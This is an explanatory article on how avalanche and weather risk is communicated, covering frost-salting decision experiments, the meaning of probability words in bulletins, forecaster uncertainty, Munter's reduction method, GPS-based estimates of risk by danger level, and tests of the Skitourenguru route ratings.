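An instruction such as "avoid steep slopes today" is based on someone's decision about how much risk is worth taking. Some psychologists and weather researchers would rather leave that decision to the reader. They argue that people choose better when forecasters state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that estimate, because people have different things to gain and lose. A 20% chance of frost hardly matters to someone whose car is in a garage, but a fruit grower may want to spend the night heating the orchard.

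Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs p × L on average, so protection pays when p is greater than C/L. If salting a road costs $1,000 and avoids a $6,000 penalty for frost, it pays when the probability of frost is above one in six, or about 17%. If the salt cost $3,000, the threshold would be 50%. A forecaster who only announces frost has to choose one threshold for everybody, while a stated probability lets each reader apply their own.

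### Experiments with frost and road salt

Psychologists at the University of Washington adapted a computer game built around this calculation. LeClerc (2014) describes it in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his dissertation under Susan Joslyn. Students managed a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, either paid $1,000 for salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, and then learned the actual temperature. They earned a few dollars in cash for good results.

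The table shows how far, on average, the students' choices fell short of the best possible ones each night. LeClerc calculated the shortfall from the chance of frost, so a lucky gamble did not count as a good decision.

| What students saw | Average shortfall | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 |
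| Temperature and a percentage chance of frost | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $205 | 2.82 |

The advice always used the 17% rule, so a student who followed it would have made the best choice every night. Yet students who received the advice did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc suggests that they may have distrusted the advice because it was based on a threshold nobody had explained and usually told them to salt on nights when no frost came.

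These figures come from students who started with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The format made no significant difference among those who started with the less accurate set.

The students who saw a percentage also improved on only one kind of error. On nights just below the 17% threshold, they salted unnecessarily 10% of the time, compared with 30% for students who saw only the temperature. But on nights just above it, they failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51%. Those who described using a percentage threshold gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a frequency mentioned comparing the cost of the salt with the penalty. They knew how likely frost was, but still had to work out what probability justified salting. This result is awkward for an avalanche warning service, because failing to act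 is the error that kills people.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the game to study false alarms. Most students now received advice, and the researchers varied how often it proved unnecessary. According to the dissertation, the penalty was $5,000, so salting was worth its cost once the chance of frost reached 20%. Even when the advice followed that threshold exactly, no frost came on 64% of the nights when it recommended salt. When protection costs much less than the loss it prevents, good advice to use it will usually look wrong afterwards. Avalanche forecasters have the same difficulty, because most people who ignore a warning come home unharmed.

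Adding the probability of frost to the advice significantly improved students' decisions and made them follow the advice more. Making the advice slightly less cautious, to reduce false alarms, did neither. With the threshold at 20%, adding the probability cut the average shortfall from about $130 to $71 a night. A reader who knows that the chance was 25% has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

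Another experiment with the same kind of choice, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that firm recommendations were better at getting people to carry on as usual, while probabilities were better at getting them to respond to an alarm. A forecast with both kept most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation did not appear to adequately replace giving the figures. Together, the two experiments favour adding a probability to travel advice over replacing the advice with it.

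Rare events are harder. In another version of the game, LeClerc let students buy a special salt for extreme cold, 0 °F (−18 °C) or below. It cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so it was again worth buying when the chance of such cold was about 17% or higher. Some students saw that chance as a percentage, while others saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, so a 10% chance was shown as odds "3.5 times greater".

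When the chance was 31%, only 29% of the students who saw the percentage bought the special salt. Relative odds led more students to buy it at every level of risk, including when it was a waste of money. At a 10% chance, 41% of the students who saw relative odds bought it, compared with 15% of those who saw the percentage. On ordinary nights, the percentage group made the best decisions. A forecaster who mainly wants people to be careful might therefore choose a different format from one who wants them to weigh costs and benefits well.

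An avalanche on a particular slope is also a rare event with a severe outcome, but the students had an easier problem than a skier does. They knew both costs in dollars, saw the result of every decision, and received probabilities that matched how often it froze in the game. A skier can hardly put a dollar value on a good descent or on her life, and avalanche forecasters have no comparable probability to give her.

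### What "likely" means in a bulletin

Forecasters who don't give numbers usually use words such as "possible" and "likely". Ebert, Miller and colleagues, in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), asked users of the Scottish avalanche bulletin and 19 of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters to turn such words into numbers. The table shows how many slopes out of 100 they expected to avalanche.

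| Phrase | Users' average | Forecasters' average | Forecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering is possible | 28 | 23 | 2 to 50 |
| Triggering is likely | 50 | 48 | 8 to 64 |
| Triggering is very likely | 72 | 72 | 28 to 90 |

The averages agree closely, but individuals differ widely. A forecaster who thinks of "likely" as 8 slopes in 100 may be writing for a skier who reads it as 80, and neither would notice. The same misunderstanding can happen when a doctor or a chatbot describes a risk.

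The answers also depended on the number format the researchers asked for. When users gave a number of slopes out of 100, 54% of them put "likely" at 50 or less, but only 18% did when they gave a percentage chance. Numbers are therefore not a fully neutral way to state probability, because the format can affect people's answers even when the values are mathematically the same, as with "50%" and "50 in 100".

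One remedy is to print a range of numbers beside each word. Thumlert, Stefan and Langeland (2024), in *Assessing and Communicating Likelihood and Probability of Snow Avalanches*, cite several studies in support, including two by Budescu and colleagues (2009 and 2014) on how numerical ranges affect readers' understanding of the verbal terms in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Thumlert and colleagues conclude from this and similar research that defining the words improves communication.

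A proposed scale for avalanche forecasters defines "likely" as 50 to 75% and "unlikely" as 0.1 to 5%. A percentage also needs a reference class, the set of cases it refers to. A 60% chance of an avalanche could mean that 60% of slopes will release, or that at least one avalanche has a 60% chance of occurring somewhere in a mountain range. These are very different risks for a skier. On the proposed scale, the percentage applies to the start zones (the places where avalanches begin) where the forecaster expects a given avalanche problem. Suppose a valley has 100 start zones and she expects wind slabs in 16 of them. If she calls avalanches there "likely", she expects about 8 to 12.

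Thumlert and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages may be too high for real avalanches. They cite a study of two extreme avalanche periods near Davos that found avalanche activity in 13% of the potential release areas. The study measured area rather than counting start zones, so the comparison is rough. Still, if 13% is typical of the worst days, forecasters would rarely have reason to use "likely".

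Public bulletins face a dilemma in choosing words for probability. Ebert and colleagues suppose that at 4-High, a person crossing a given slope has a 10 to 20% chance of triggering an avalanche. In ordinary English that outcome is unlikely, but it would be irresponsible to tell skiers that avalanches are unlikely on such a day. Calling them "likely" would overstate the chance several times over. If forecasters printed the real figure, many people might decide it was small enough to ignore, particularly at lower danger levels. A single figure for a region would also hide how the chance varies with the slope and the skier's behavior.

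Ebert and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. Forecasters can describe how easily a person could set off an avalanche, as the proposed European scale does with "can easily be triggered". That wording describes the snow, not how often skiers trigger avalanches. Or forecasters can state relative risk, for example that triggering is up to ten times as probable today as yesterday, if the data support this. The frost experiment suggests that such a comparison would make people more cautious, including some who had little reason to be. Ten times a very small risk may still be small, so readers also need to know the starting risk.

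### How sure the forecaster is

Even an accurate probability leaves out how much the forecaster knows. She may say 10% because she has plenty of observations and avalanches are rare in such conditions, or because clouds have hidden the mountains for a week and 10% is her best guess. *Caution* (2025), an article in the mountaineering magazine bergundsteigen by researchers who study avalanche bulletins, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty.

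Randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains no matter how much we learn, as with the roll of a die. Lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when a system is too complex to understand fully, and better observations and models can reduce it. A forecaster may not know exactly when a storm will arrive, or whether a weak layer extends into a valley that nobody has visited. Ambiguity arises when people can interpret the same information in several ways, because observations conflict or a word such as "likely" is vague.

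Randomness and lack of knowledge are hard to separate in snow. A weak spot is either there or not before the skier arrives, but nobody can dig up the whole slope to find out, so for her it is effectively random. The distinction is still useful in practice. If forecasters lack observations from a valley, they can send someone there or ask the public for reports. They can also remove some ambiguity by rewriting a sentence. The remaining uncertainty is a reason for the skier to leave a wider margin of safety.

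Warning services have no consistent way to express any of this. Avalanche Canada puts a statement of confidence at the end of its bulletins, where it gives readers little practical help. US services have no fixed place for uncertainty. One US forecaster wrote in a bulletin's summary that the new snow might be sensitive or might be stable, which the magazine article translates as "Sorry, I don't know." The Utah forecaster Drew Hardesty published an exchange in which a new colleague at another centre complained that professionals discuss uncertainty constantly but have no good standard way to share it with the public.

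Some forecasters have started by addressing uncertainty in their own procedures. After an avalanche hit a settlement that already had a local warning system in 2017, investigators recommended a checklist to identify the uncertainty in each assessment. Øien, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2023) developed one in *Uncertainty assesment and communication in site-specific avalanche warning*. A checklist can make forecasters state what they don't know, but recreationists still have to decide how to act on that uncertainty.

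### A survey of 1,313 bulletin readers

Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada worked with the Colorado Avalanche Information Center (CAIC) and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research to find out how readers respond to uncertainty information. *Users' Awareness and Response to Uncertainty Information in Public Avalanche Forecasts* (Latosuo, Haegeli and colleagues, 2024) analyses answers from 1,313 people to an online survey run in spring 2024. Three quarters of the participants were men, and most had at least introductory avalanche training.

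Each person first read a realistic avalanche bulletin with no explicit statement of uncertainty, then three from a set of 60 modified bulletins. The researchers had added sentences on how uncertain the forecaster was about the timing of the danger and the location of the avalanche problem, and on the quality of the observations. Some versions also stated the overall uncertainty in the summary, such as a "very low amount of uncertainty (Level 1 of 5)". Some advised readers how to cope with the uncertainty, for example by starting and finishing early.

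After each bulletin, participants rated how much uncertainty the forecaster had faced and said whether they would consider going into the backcountry. They also rated how useful the bulletin was for that decision and how hard it was to understand. Participants were also asked how such information would affect their trust in the warning service.

Participants perceived substantially more uncertainty in the bulletins with added sentences than in the first one. They responded most to the quality of observations, and only about half as much to uncertainty about location or timing. They were somewhat aware that persistent weak layers are harder to forecast than new snow or wind slabs, but they did not realise that wet slabs are also very difficult to forecast.

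The overall statement helped readers add up several sources of uncertainty. Their estimates rose as the number of highly uncertain factors went from zero to two, but beyond that they kept rising only when the statement was included. A one-line summary is useful because a skier who reads separately that the timing, the location and the observations are uncertain may not notice how little the forecaster knows overall.

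People who perceived more uncertainty were less willing to enter avalanche terrain. They also found the bulletin less useful for their decision, although the added information did not make it harder to understand. About 70% said they would trust the warning service more if it included such information, and 5% said they would trust it less.

### Does stating uncertainty have a downside?

The researchers concluded in bergundsteigen that including uncertainty has clear benefits "with no real downsides". They explain the lower usefulness ratings by noting that uncertain conditions make decisions harder. Everyone would prefer a more certain bulletin, but on some days forecasters cannot honestly write one. This explanation is reasonable, and usefulness ratings are a poor measure of how well people decide. But readers who find bulletins less useful may open them less often, and a survey taken at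 one sitting cannot rule that out. The researchers also say that readers will need guidance on how to use the information, so adding it without guidance has at least one downside.

The evidence on caution is also weaker than it looks. Participants answered yes or no about an imaginary trip, without pressure from friends or the temptation of fresh snow. Some may have been cautious by nature, which could explain both why they perceived more uncertainty and why they chose to stay at home. Everyone also read the unmodified bulletin first, so some of the rise in perceived uncertainty may have come from being asked about it repeatedly. Comparisons among the modified bulletins avoid that last problem.

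The survey also had no right answer. In the frost game, researchers could calculate whether a student had bought too much or too little protection. In the survey, they could only see that people became more cautious, which is an improvement on some days but means missing an outing unnecessarily on others.

If people are more careful when they perceive more uncertainty, a statement that uncertainty is very low may encourage some to go out. That would be a serious mistake on a day when the forecaster is sure that a weak layer is widespread and easy to trigger. Hurried readers could also easily confuse an uncertainty level from 1 to 5 with a danger level from 1 to 5 if the bulletin showed them side by side. Forecasters could avoid this by writing "we are confident that the danger is high".

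The result on trust is more convincing because it agrees with the frost experiments. People in the survey only predicted how their trust would change, but the students in the first salting game rated their trust after seeing some forecasts miss. Those who had seen probabilities still gave higher ratings, at least if they had begun with the more accurate forecasts. Fear of looking incompetent is therefore a poor reason for a warning service to hide its uncertainty.

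After the survey, the team began interviewing forecasters in Colorado and Canada, with plans to design prototype bulletins and test them with users. In February 2026, Eeva Latosuo, who leads the research, and Brian Lazar, CAIC's deputy director, discussed their work in the Utah Avalanche Center podcast episode *Finding the Goldilocks Zone for Uncertainty in the Avalanche Forecast* (2026). One question was how prominent uncertainty should be in a bulletin. A bulletin may say too much about uncertainty, especially for readers with little training. CAIC's *Snow Pool*, a standing panel of volunteers, invites people with and without avalanche training to take surveys, so the researchers could use it to compare how the two groups respond.

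## The case for calculating the risk of a particular route

An avalanche bulletin describes the danger across a whole region, but a skier takes only one route through it. Some mountain guides and statisticians therefore calculate the risk of a planned route by combining the bulletin's danger level with the steepness, elevation and aspect of the slopes along it. They give the skier the result as a number or a colour.

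### Munter's reduction method

The Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter argued in the early 1990s that people could estimate the risk of a single slope in minutes, without digging into the snow. He published his full reduction method in 1997. Munter (2001), in *Reduktionsmethode*, states it as a formula:

residual risk = danger potential ÷ (reduction factor × reduction factor × …)

A slope is acceptable if the result is 1 or less. The danger potential doubles with each level, from 2 at 1-Low to 4 at 2-Moderate and 8 at 3-Considerable. At 4-High, Munter drops the calculation and tells people to stay on slopes of less than 30 degrees. The reduction factors are for choices that make an accident less likely.

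| Choice | Reduction factor |
|---|---|
| Steepest part of the slope is 35–39° | 2 |
| Steepest part is around 35° | 3 |
| Steepest part is 30–34° | 4 |
| Avoid slopes facing north-west to north-east | 2 |
| Avoid the whole northern half | 3 |
| Avoid the elevations and aspects named in the bulletin | 4 |
| Choose a slope that people ski constantly | 2 |
| Small group (two to four people), or a large group that spreads out | 2 |
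| Small group that spreads out | 3 |

A skier may use at most one steepness factor, one aspect factor and one group factor. When the danger level is 3-Considerable, she must use one of the steepness factors. The factors for aspect and for constantly skied slopes don't count when the snow is wet.

PowderGuide's *3x3 Filtermethode Reduktionsmethode* calculates the risk of a tour for three experienced skiers on a day rated 3-Considerable. The danger potential is 8. The steepest part of their slope is about 34 degrees, which gives a reduction factor of 4. The slope faces north-east, which gives no reduction factor. Their small group size gives a factor of 2. The residual risk is 8 ÷ (4 × 2) = 1, which is just acceptable. If they also keep well apart, the group factor rises to 3 and the risk falls to 8 ÷ (4 × 3), or about 0.7.

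Now suppose the map shows that the steepest part is 38 degrees. Even with the skiers spread out, the result is 8 ÷ (2 × 3), or about 1.3, and they should go somewhere else. If the danger had been 2-Moderate, the result would have been about 0.7. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on a mountain, and it shows the skiers that they can accept a higher danger level if they choose a gentler slope.

Munter tested the method by applying it to past accidents. More than 70% of the victims had been on tours with a residual risk above 1, so in principle they could have avoided the accident by checking a bulletin and a map at home. He aimed for no more than one avalanche death per 100,000 ski tours, which he compared to the risk of a summer hike.

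Several other rules, including Stop or Go and the SnowCard, grew out of his idea of linking the danger level to steepness. The Swiss graphical reduction method is a chart with slope angle on one axis and danger level on the other, coloured green, orange and red. Canada's Avaluator replaces the slope angle with a three-level rating of the terrain.

### What accident records leave out

The designers of all these rules knew a good deal about where and when accidents happened, but very little about how many people had skied the same kind of slope safely. Nobody can calculate the risk without that number. Hartl (2022), in *World of Science*, explains that Munter's method implicitly assumes people ski equally often everywhere.

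Accident counts alone don't show how dangerous a slope is, because they also depend on how often people ski there. In Switzerland, avalanche accidents are 3.6 times as common on north-facing slopes as on south-west-facing ones. But skiers like the powder that lasts on shady slopes and go there about 1.7 times as often, so the risk per visit is only 2.1 times as high.

The missing number also makes it hard to judge whether a rule is any good. Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues, in *Improving avalanche risk assessment for backcountry ski tours*, point out that allowing ski tours only at 1-Low would prevent about 95% of accidents. It would also rule out about three quarters of all ski touring. Munter wrote that the best method is the one that best balances risk against what people give up. He used a German Alpine Club company's records of planned tours to estimate how much touring his most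 lenient limits would rule out, but he had no broad record of where people actually went.

### Counting the tours that ended safely

GPS tracks supplied that record. In *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken*, Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021) collected tracks from 7,355 ski and snowboard tours in Switzerland over the 14 winters from 2005/06 to 2018/19. People had posted most of them on mountaineering websites with a report on conditions. The researchers placed a point every 10 metres along each track and discarded those in dense forest or on flat ground far from any steep slope. That left about 2.1 million points in potential avalanche terrain.

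They compared these with SLF's records of avalanches that had caught at least one ski tourer. They used only days when the bulletin warned of dry avalanches, and 784 accidents met all the criteria. For each accident and each GPS point, they looked up the bulletin from the evening before. Every point where nothing happened counted as a "non-event".

| Danger level | Accidents | GPS points | Share of travel | Accidents per 100,000 points | Risk relative to 1-Low |
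|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Low | 29 | 532,022 | 25% | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2-Moderate | 353 | 1,183,560 | 55% | 29.8 | 5.5 |
| 3-Considerable | 401 | 421,033 | 20% | 95.2 | 17.5 |
| 4-High | 1 | 1,056 | under 0.1% | 94.7 | 17.4 |

The accident rates in the fifth column are far too high to be real probabilities, because the accident records cover the whole country while the tracks cover only a tiny sample of tours. Degraeuwe and colleagues estimate that a slightly larger version of the GPS data represents about one two-thousandth of Swiss ski touring. If that fraction is the same at every danger level, dividing one rate by another cancels it out. On that assumption, the risk rises by a factor of 5.5 from 1-Low to 2-Moderate, which is (353 ÷ 1,183,560) ÷ (29 ÷ 532,022), and by a factor of 3.2 from 2-Moderate to 3-Considerable.

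The risk rises by factors of 5.5 and 3.2 over the two steps, which together give roughly the 17.5 in the table. The geometric mean of these factors is 4.2, so the risk roughly quadruples per step on average, whereas Munter had assumed that it doubled.

The estimates are considerably uncertain at the bottom of the scale, because only 29 accidents happened at 1-Low. The 95% confidence interval is 3.7 to 8.0 for the first step and 2.8 to 3.7 for the second. Both intervals exclude Munter's factor of two. Earlier studies of Swiss ski touring had found a factor between 2.5 and 3, while a group of experts estimating the chance of triggering a potentially fatal avalanche had suggested ten. The GPS study is the best of these measurements, but nobody should state the factor more precisely than "about four".

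### One accident at level 4

The estimate for 4-High in the last row of the table is based on too little data to show that 4-High is no more dangerous than 3-Considerable. The 1,056 points add up to less than 11 kilometres of skiing in avalanche terrain over 14 winters, with a single accident. One more accident would have doubled the estimated risk, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 127 times the risk at 1-Low.

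Degraeuwe and colleagues had a few more winters of data and estimated that the risk rises about tenfold from 3-Considerable to 4-High, with an interval from 4 to 20. This estimate is still imprecise, but it fits the definitions of the levels much better. The near absence of tracks on 4-High days also shows that most ski tourers stay out of avalanche terrain on those days.

### Risk after people have adapted

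The figures in the table describe the risk skiers took after reading the bulletin, looking at the snow and choosing their slopes, so they don't show what would happen if people skied the same slopes every day regardless of the danger.

Winkler and colleagues checked how much skiers adapted to the danger level. At higher levels people spent less time in avalanche terrain, but this doesn't distort the comparison, because the calculation divides accidents by the distance people covered there. Inside avalanche terrain, their behaviour changed surprisingly little. The median slope angle fell by only 0.7 degrees per danger level. The steepest section of a typical tour fell from 41 degrees at 1-Low to 37 at 3-Considerable, and the median elevation dropped by a little over 200 metres.

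The risk for a skier who made no such adjustments would probably rise somewhat more steeply than in the table. The researchers also couldn't tell whether skiers spot unstable places equally well, or post their tracks equally often, at every danger level. If people who tour at 3-Considerable are less likely to post their tracks, the study overstates the risk at that level.

Winkler, Techel and Schmudlach (2022), in *Lawinenrisiko auf Skitouren*, reject the idea that skiers should adapt until the risk is the same every day. To bring the risk at 2-Moderate down to that at 1-Low, people would have to give up nearly all tours on half the days of the winter. They could also equalise the risk by skiing many more steep slopes at 1-Low, but this would make those days more dangerous. The three researchers regard the acceptable level of risk as a personal decision, as do those who want forecasters to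 state probabilities.

### What the core zone and the terrain add

The risk was 5.8 times as high inside the core zone as outside it. This is more than the factor of 4.2 between neighbouring danger levels, so the data support the custom of assuming the danger is one level lower outside the core zone. Munter allowed a reduction of two levels, which is usually too much.

The custom fails in one situation, on slopes above the critical elevation that face away from the critical aspects. At 3-Considerable, the risk there was about 1.5 times the risk inside the core zone at 2-Moderate. A skier on a high south-facing slope who assumes 2-Moderate because the bulletin names only northern slopes would underestimate her risk. Winkler and colleagues suggest that she deduct a level there only if no part of the slope faces a critical direction, since a bowl may face several ways. They would allow deducting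 two levels on slopes more than 400 metres below the critical elevation.

Elevation affected risk more than the older rules assumed, and aspect affected it less. The risk rose about fourfold between 1,900 and 2,700 metres, equivalent to a whole danger level, yet neither Munter's method nor the European methods derived from it had a separate factor for elevation. Munter gave a reduction factor of 3 for avoiding slopes in the northern half of the compass. His method assumed that each level doubles the danger, so this was worth more than one and a half levels. In the GPS data, the factor for avoiding northern slopes is 1.7 and the factor for a danger level is about 4, so avoiding those slopes is worth less than half a level.

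Swiss bulletins don't name a core zone at 1-Low, which officially means that all slopes are equally affected. The researchers searched the data for the boundaries that best separated risky from less risky terrain. They found that the risk was about six times as high above 2,000 metres on slopes facing west through north to south-east as it was elsewhere. They chose these boundaries after seeing the accidents, of which there were only 29, so the true difference may well be smaller.

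The type of avalanche problem made no significant difference to risk in the 2021 study. In the two winters after that, when SLF's forecasters had begun assigning problems by fixed rules, persistent weak layers carried about one and a half times the risk of other problems at the same danger level. That difference is meaningful if it holds up, but small compared with the effect of the danger level.

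### How many deaths per touring day?

How much a factor of 17.5 matters depends on the risk a skier starts from. Winkler, Fischer and Techel (2016), in *Avalanche risk in winter backcountry touring*, estimated that risk from three national surveys in which 23,000 Swiss residents described the sports they did. They compared the number of touring days with avalanche deaths over eleven winters and found 0.87 deaths per 100,000 days of ski touring, just within Munter's limit of one death per 100,000 tours. The rate for snowshoers was 0.15.

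The number of days is the weak point of the estimate. People asked how often they go touring tend to give the number of days they wish they went, so the researchers used the median answer instead of the mean, which reduced the total by a third. Other estimates for ski touring range from 0.6 per 100,000 days in France in the 1980s to Munter's 2.8 for the same decade. An average also hides large differences between people. Men on skis had a rate of 1.1, more than three times that of women on skis.

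Combining this baseline with the GPS study gives a rough estimate of the risk at each danger level. If deaths follow the same pattern as accidents, and a skier covers the same distance in avalanche terrain each day, her risk of dying on a given day would be about 1 in 770,000 at 1-Low, 1 in 140,000 at 2-Moderate and 1 in 44,000 at 3-Considerable. These daily risks are small, but someone who tours 20 days a winter for 30 years, always at 3-Considerable, would have a total risk of about 1 in 75. These figures are for average behaviour, and a person's choice of slope can change the risk far more than the danger level does.

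### How Skitourenguru rates a route

Software can take more of this into account than a person with a map. Günter Schmudlach, a Swiss software developer who worked on the GPS study, runs the website Skitourenguru. Every day it combines the latest bulletins with a digital terrain model and colours each section of thousands of ski routes across the Alps green, orange or red. A skier can see that most of her route is green but one short slope below the summit is red.

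The site began using the quantitative reduction method in the winter of 2018/19. For each point on a route, the software outlines the surrounding slope that could release an avalanche onto the skier. It combines the steepness, size, shape and forest cover of that slope into one number, and the information in the bulletin into another. The risk for each pair of numbers is the density of past accidents with that pair divided by the density of travel with it. PowderGuide's *The quantitative reduction method QRM* reports that half of the accidents happened on 2% of the distance people travelled. If so, skiers could avoid much of the risk by changing short sections of their routes.

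Degraeuwe and colleagues developed a successor called SLABS, using 1,250 accidents and 5.78 million GPS points. It is a form of logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of an event from several factors at once:

logit(p) = constant + f(slope angle) + a × danger level + g(height above the critical elevation) + b × share of critical aspects

Here p is the probability that a point is an accident, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The curves f and g and the numbers a and b are fitted to the data. Because the terms add on a logarithmic scale, their effects on the risk multiply.

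| Change, with everything else equal | Risk multiplies by |
|---|---|
| Slope of 35° instead of 30° | 4.9 |
| Slope of 40° instead of 35° | 3.2 |
| Slope of 45° instead of 40° | 1.4 |
| One danger level higher | 4.3 |
| At the critical elevation instead of 500 m below it | 5.3 |
| 500 m above the critical elevation instead of at it | 2.7 |
| Entirely within the critical aspects instead of outside them | 3.4 |

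Suppose one skier is on a 40-degree slope at danger level 2-Moderate and another is on a 30-degree slope at 3-Considerable, with everything else equal. The steeper slope multiplies the first skier's risk by 4.9 × 3.2, or nearly 16, while the higher danger level multiplies the second skier's by only 4.3. The first skier's risk is therefore more than three times the second's, and a reader who compared only the danger levels would choose the riskier slope. This is the strongest reason to calculate the risk of a particular route. Across all combinations, the estimated risk varies by a factor of about 100,000.

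### Tests of the route ratings

Once researchers had travel data, they could compare how many accidents each method would prevent with how much skiing it would rule out. Degraeuwe and colleagues applied four methods to the Swiss accidents and GPS points. The table shows the results in avalanche terrain for a cautious skier, who avoids everything rated as elevated or high risk, and a bolder one, who avoids only high risk.

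| Method | Cautious: accidents avoided | Cautious: travel given up | Bolder: accidents avoided | Bolder: travel given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munter's reduction method | 85% | 41% | 44% | 9% |
| Graphical reduction method | 87% | 29% | 63% | 11% |
| Quantitative reduction method | 84% | 26% | 63% | 10% |
| SLABS | 83% | 20% | 62% | 9% |

For Munter's method, high risk means a result above 1, the limit Munter set, and the researchers added a stricter limit of one third for the cautious skier. The 44% is well below the 70% that Munter calculated, probably in part because the researchers treated every party as a small group whose members kept their distance from one another.

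A cautious skier who uses SLABS gives up half as much terrain as one who uses Munter's method, for nearly the same protection. But the comparison favours the two statistical methods because, unlike the older methods, they were developed from the same Swiss data used to test them. A fairer test would use accidents and tours from later winters. It would also help if someone else ran it, because Schmudlach operates the website that uses the results, an interest declared in the 2021 study. The comparison also shows only how well each method ranks places from safe to dangerous. Checking whether a stated probability is correct would take far more cases.

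Safety researchers at the German Alpine Club tested the version of Skitourenguru based on the quantitative reduction method more independently. Lukas Fritz, Florian Hellberg and their colleagues describe the test in Naturfreunde Österreich's *Tagungsband des 6. internationalen Lawinensymposiums* (2025). Experts had mapped every place where an avalanche could reach the usual routes in two touring areas in Tyrol and judged how likely an avalanche was at each place on nine days. Schmudlach calculated his software's ratings for the same places and days.

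The site marked as key passages 45% of the 106 places that experts had mapped on routes it covers. This figure makes the site look worse than it is, because the experts deliberately included every conceivable place and the site's daily colours can flag others when the danger rises. The software most often left out runout zones, where an avalanche from above could hit a skier. At danger level 3-Considerable, it ruled out fewer slopes than the SnowCard, measured against the experts' judgement.

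The software tended to rate the danger lower than the experts did when they considered the avalanche problem acute, though it largely agreed with them when they considered the problem minor or absent. It works from the regional bulletin, which does not include what the experts saw on the spot. Its ratings also changed when the researchers moved a route slightly on the map, and hardly anyone follows a planned line exactly.

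The experts could be wrong too. They started from the SnowCard rating and refined it, and nobody triggered avalanches to check their judgements. BFU, Switzerland's accident-prevention council and a partner of Skitourenguru, nevertheless called the tool reliable based on this test in a January 2026 press release, *Studie bestätigt Nutzen des Planungstools «Skitourenguru»*. It added that skiers must still recognise dangers for themselves, which matters because, according to Schmudlach, people click on about 40,000 routes a day on the site in winter.

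### Can a regional forecast apply to a single slope?

Many avalanche professionals object to calculating the risk of a particular route, because the danger level describes a region and not a single slope. They think a coloured line on a map gives a false impression of precision.

Winkler and colleagues reply that the objection holds for a single slope but not for the average of many. If a region has more weak points at 3-Considerable than at 2-Moderate, someone who crosses a thousand slopes will hit more of them at the higher level. Without this relationship across many slopes, the danger level would be no better than a random number, and forecasters could stop publishing it. The GPS data show a strong relationship, even though the bulletins were sometimes wrong.

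The reply is correct within limits. Insurers likewise set premiums for drivers without knowing who will crash. But a skier crosses one particular slope, and the average covers slopes that differ in ways the model cannot detect. Wind may have loaded some with fresh snow and stripped others bare, and some may already have dozens of tracks. Winkler, Techel and Schmudlach accept this and recommend using the statistical risk as a reference value, which the skier then adjusts based on what she observes. On a very steep slope in the core zone at 3-Considerable, she would need good reasons to lower it enough to justify going.

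It is unclear how far a skier should correct the calculated risk for what she sees. Degraeuwe and colleagues say they cannot put a number on tracks, cracking snow or local drifts, so she has to combine a calculated figure with an impression. She should clearly treat a slope coloured green as dangerous if she sees fresh cracks, but it is much less clear what she learns from seeing nothing unusual on a slope coloured red, because a persistent weak layer often gives no sign.

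The ratings are based on Swiss ski tours and dry avalanches, and don't cover wet or gliding snow. The researchers expect them to work in other Alpine countries with similar snow, provided the warning services assess danger in the same way. Because the disagreement over where a danger level applies is unresolved, software that reads a German bulletin by the Swiss rule could rate a southern slope too low. The results don't apply to off-piste skiing near lifts, where the snow and people's behaviour are different.

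Even a perfect rating of the route would not account for who is on it. The four factors in SLABS describe the snow and the terrain, so a lone skier without a transceiver gets the same colour as four well-equipped friends. Yet company and equipment can determine whether someone survives an avalanche. In the Swiss accident records, 34% of the snowshoers caught by an avalanche died, compared with 10% of the ski tourers, and snowshoers tend to carry less safety equipment.

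## Do readers understand the ratings and apply them?

Software like Skitourenguru reads the map for the skier, but with an ordinary bulletin she has to do that herself, which takes three abilities. Suppose the bulletin gives 3-Considerable, with wind slabs on northern and eastern slopes above the treeline. She has to recall that Considerable ranks above Moderate and below High, understand what the level means, for instance that a single skier can set off an avalanche, and apply the bulletin to the terrain by working out where her route crosses those slopes.

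People can have one of these abilities without the others. A local skier might avoid dangerous slopes for years without being able to list the five signal words. A student who has just finished an avalanche course might recite them but misread the map.

### Six types of bulletin user

Not everyone needs all three abilities. Anne St. Clair of Simon Fraser University interviewed winter recreationists and found that their ways of using the bulletin form a sequence, from ignoring it to analysing it in detail. In later surveys, participants chose the statement that best described them, and researchers labelled the answers A to F.

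Type A people don't normally use the bulletin. Type B readers rely mainly on the danger level to decide whether to go out. Type D readers distinguish between avalanche problems and choose terrain accordingly, and type E readers add their own assessment to the analysis. Type C falls between B and D, and type F relies on the danger level least.

The same bulletin can be good enough for a type B reader but too hard for a type D reader. A type B reader who stays at home at 3-Considerable doesn't have to know what a wind slab is, but a type D reader does, because she intends to go out and keep away from the slabs.

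### Who can recall the scale?

Morgan and colleagues surveyed 3,195 recreationists in Canada and the United States in spring 2019. They asked everyone who used the danger level at least rarely to type the levels in order from least to most severe, and accepted colours or numbers in place of words. Slightly more than two thirds of the 2,960 usable answers had all five levels in the right order. The most common mistakes were leaving out High, Extreme or Considerable.

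Training and practice made a large difference. The full scale was recalled by 93.0% of people with professional training and more than 20 days a season in the backcountry, the highest share of any group (ice climbers were grouped separately). Among people with no training and no more than 10 days a season, only 32.4% recalled it. More days out did not help everyone, since only 36.5% of untrained snowmobilers and snowshoers with more than 10 days a season recalled the full scale.

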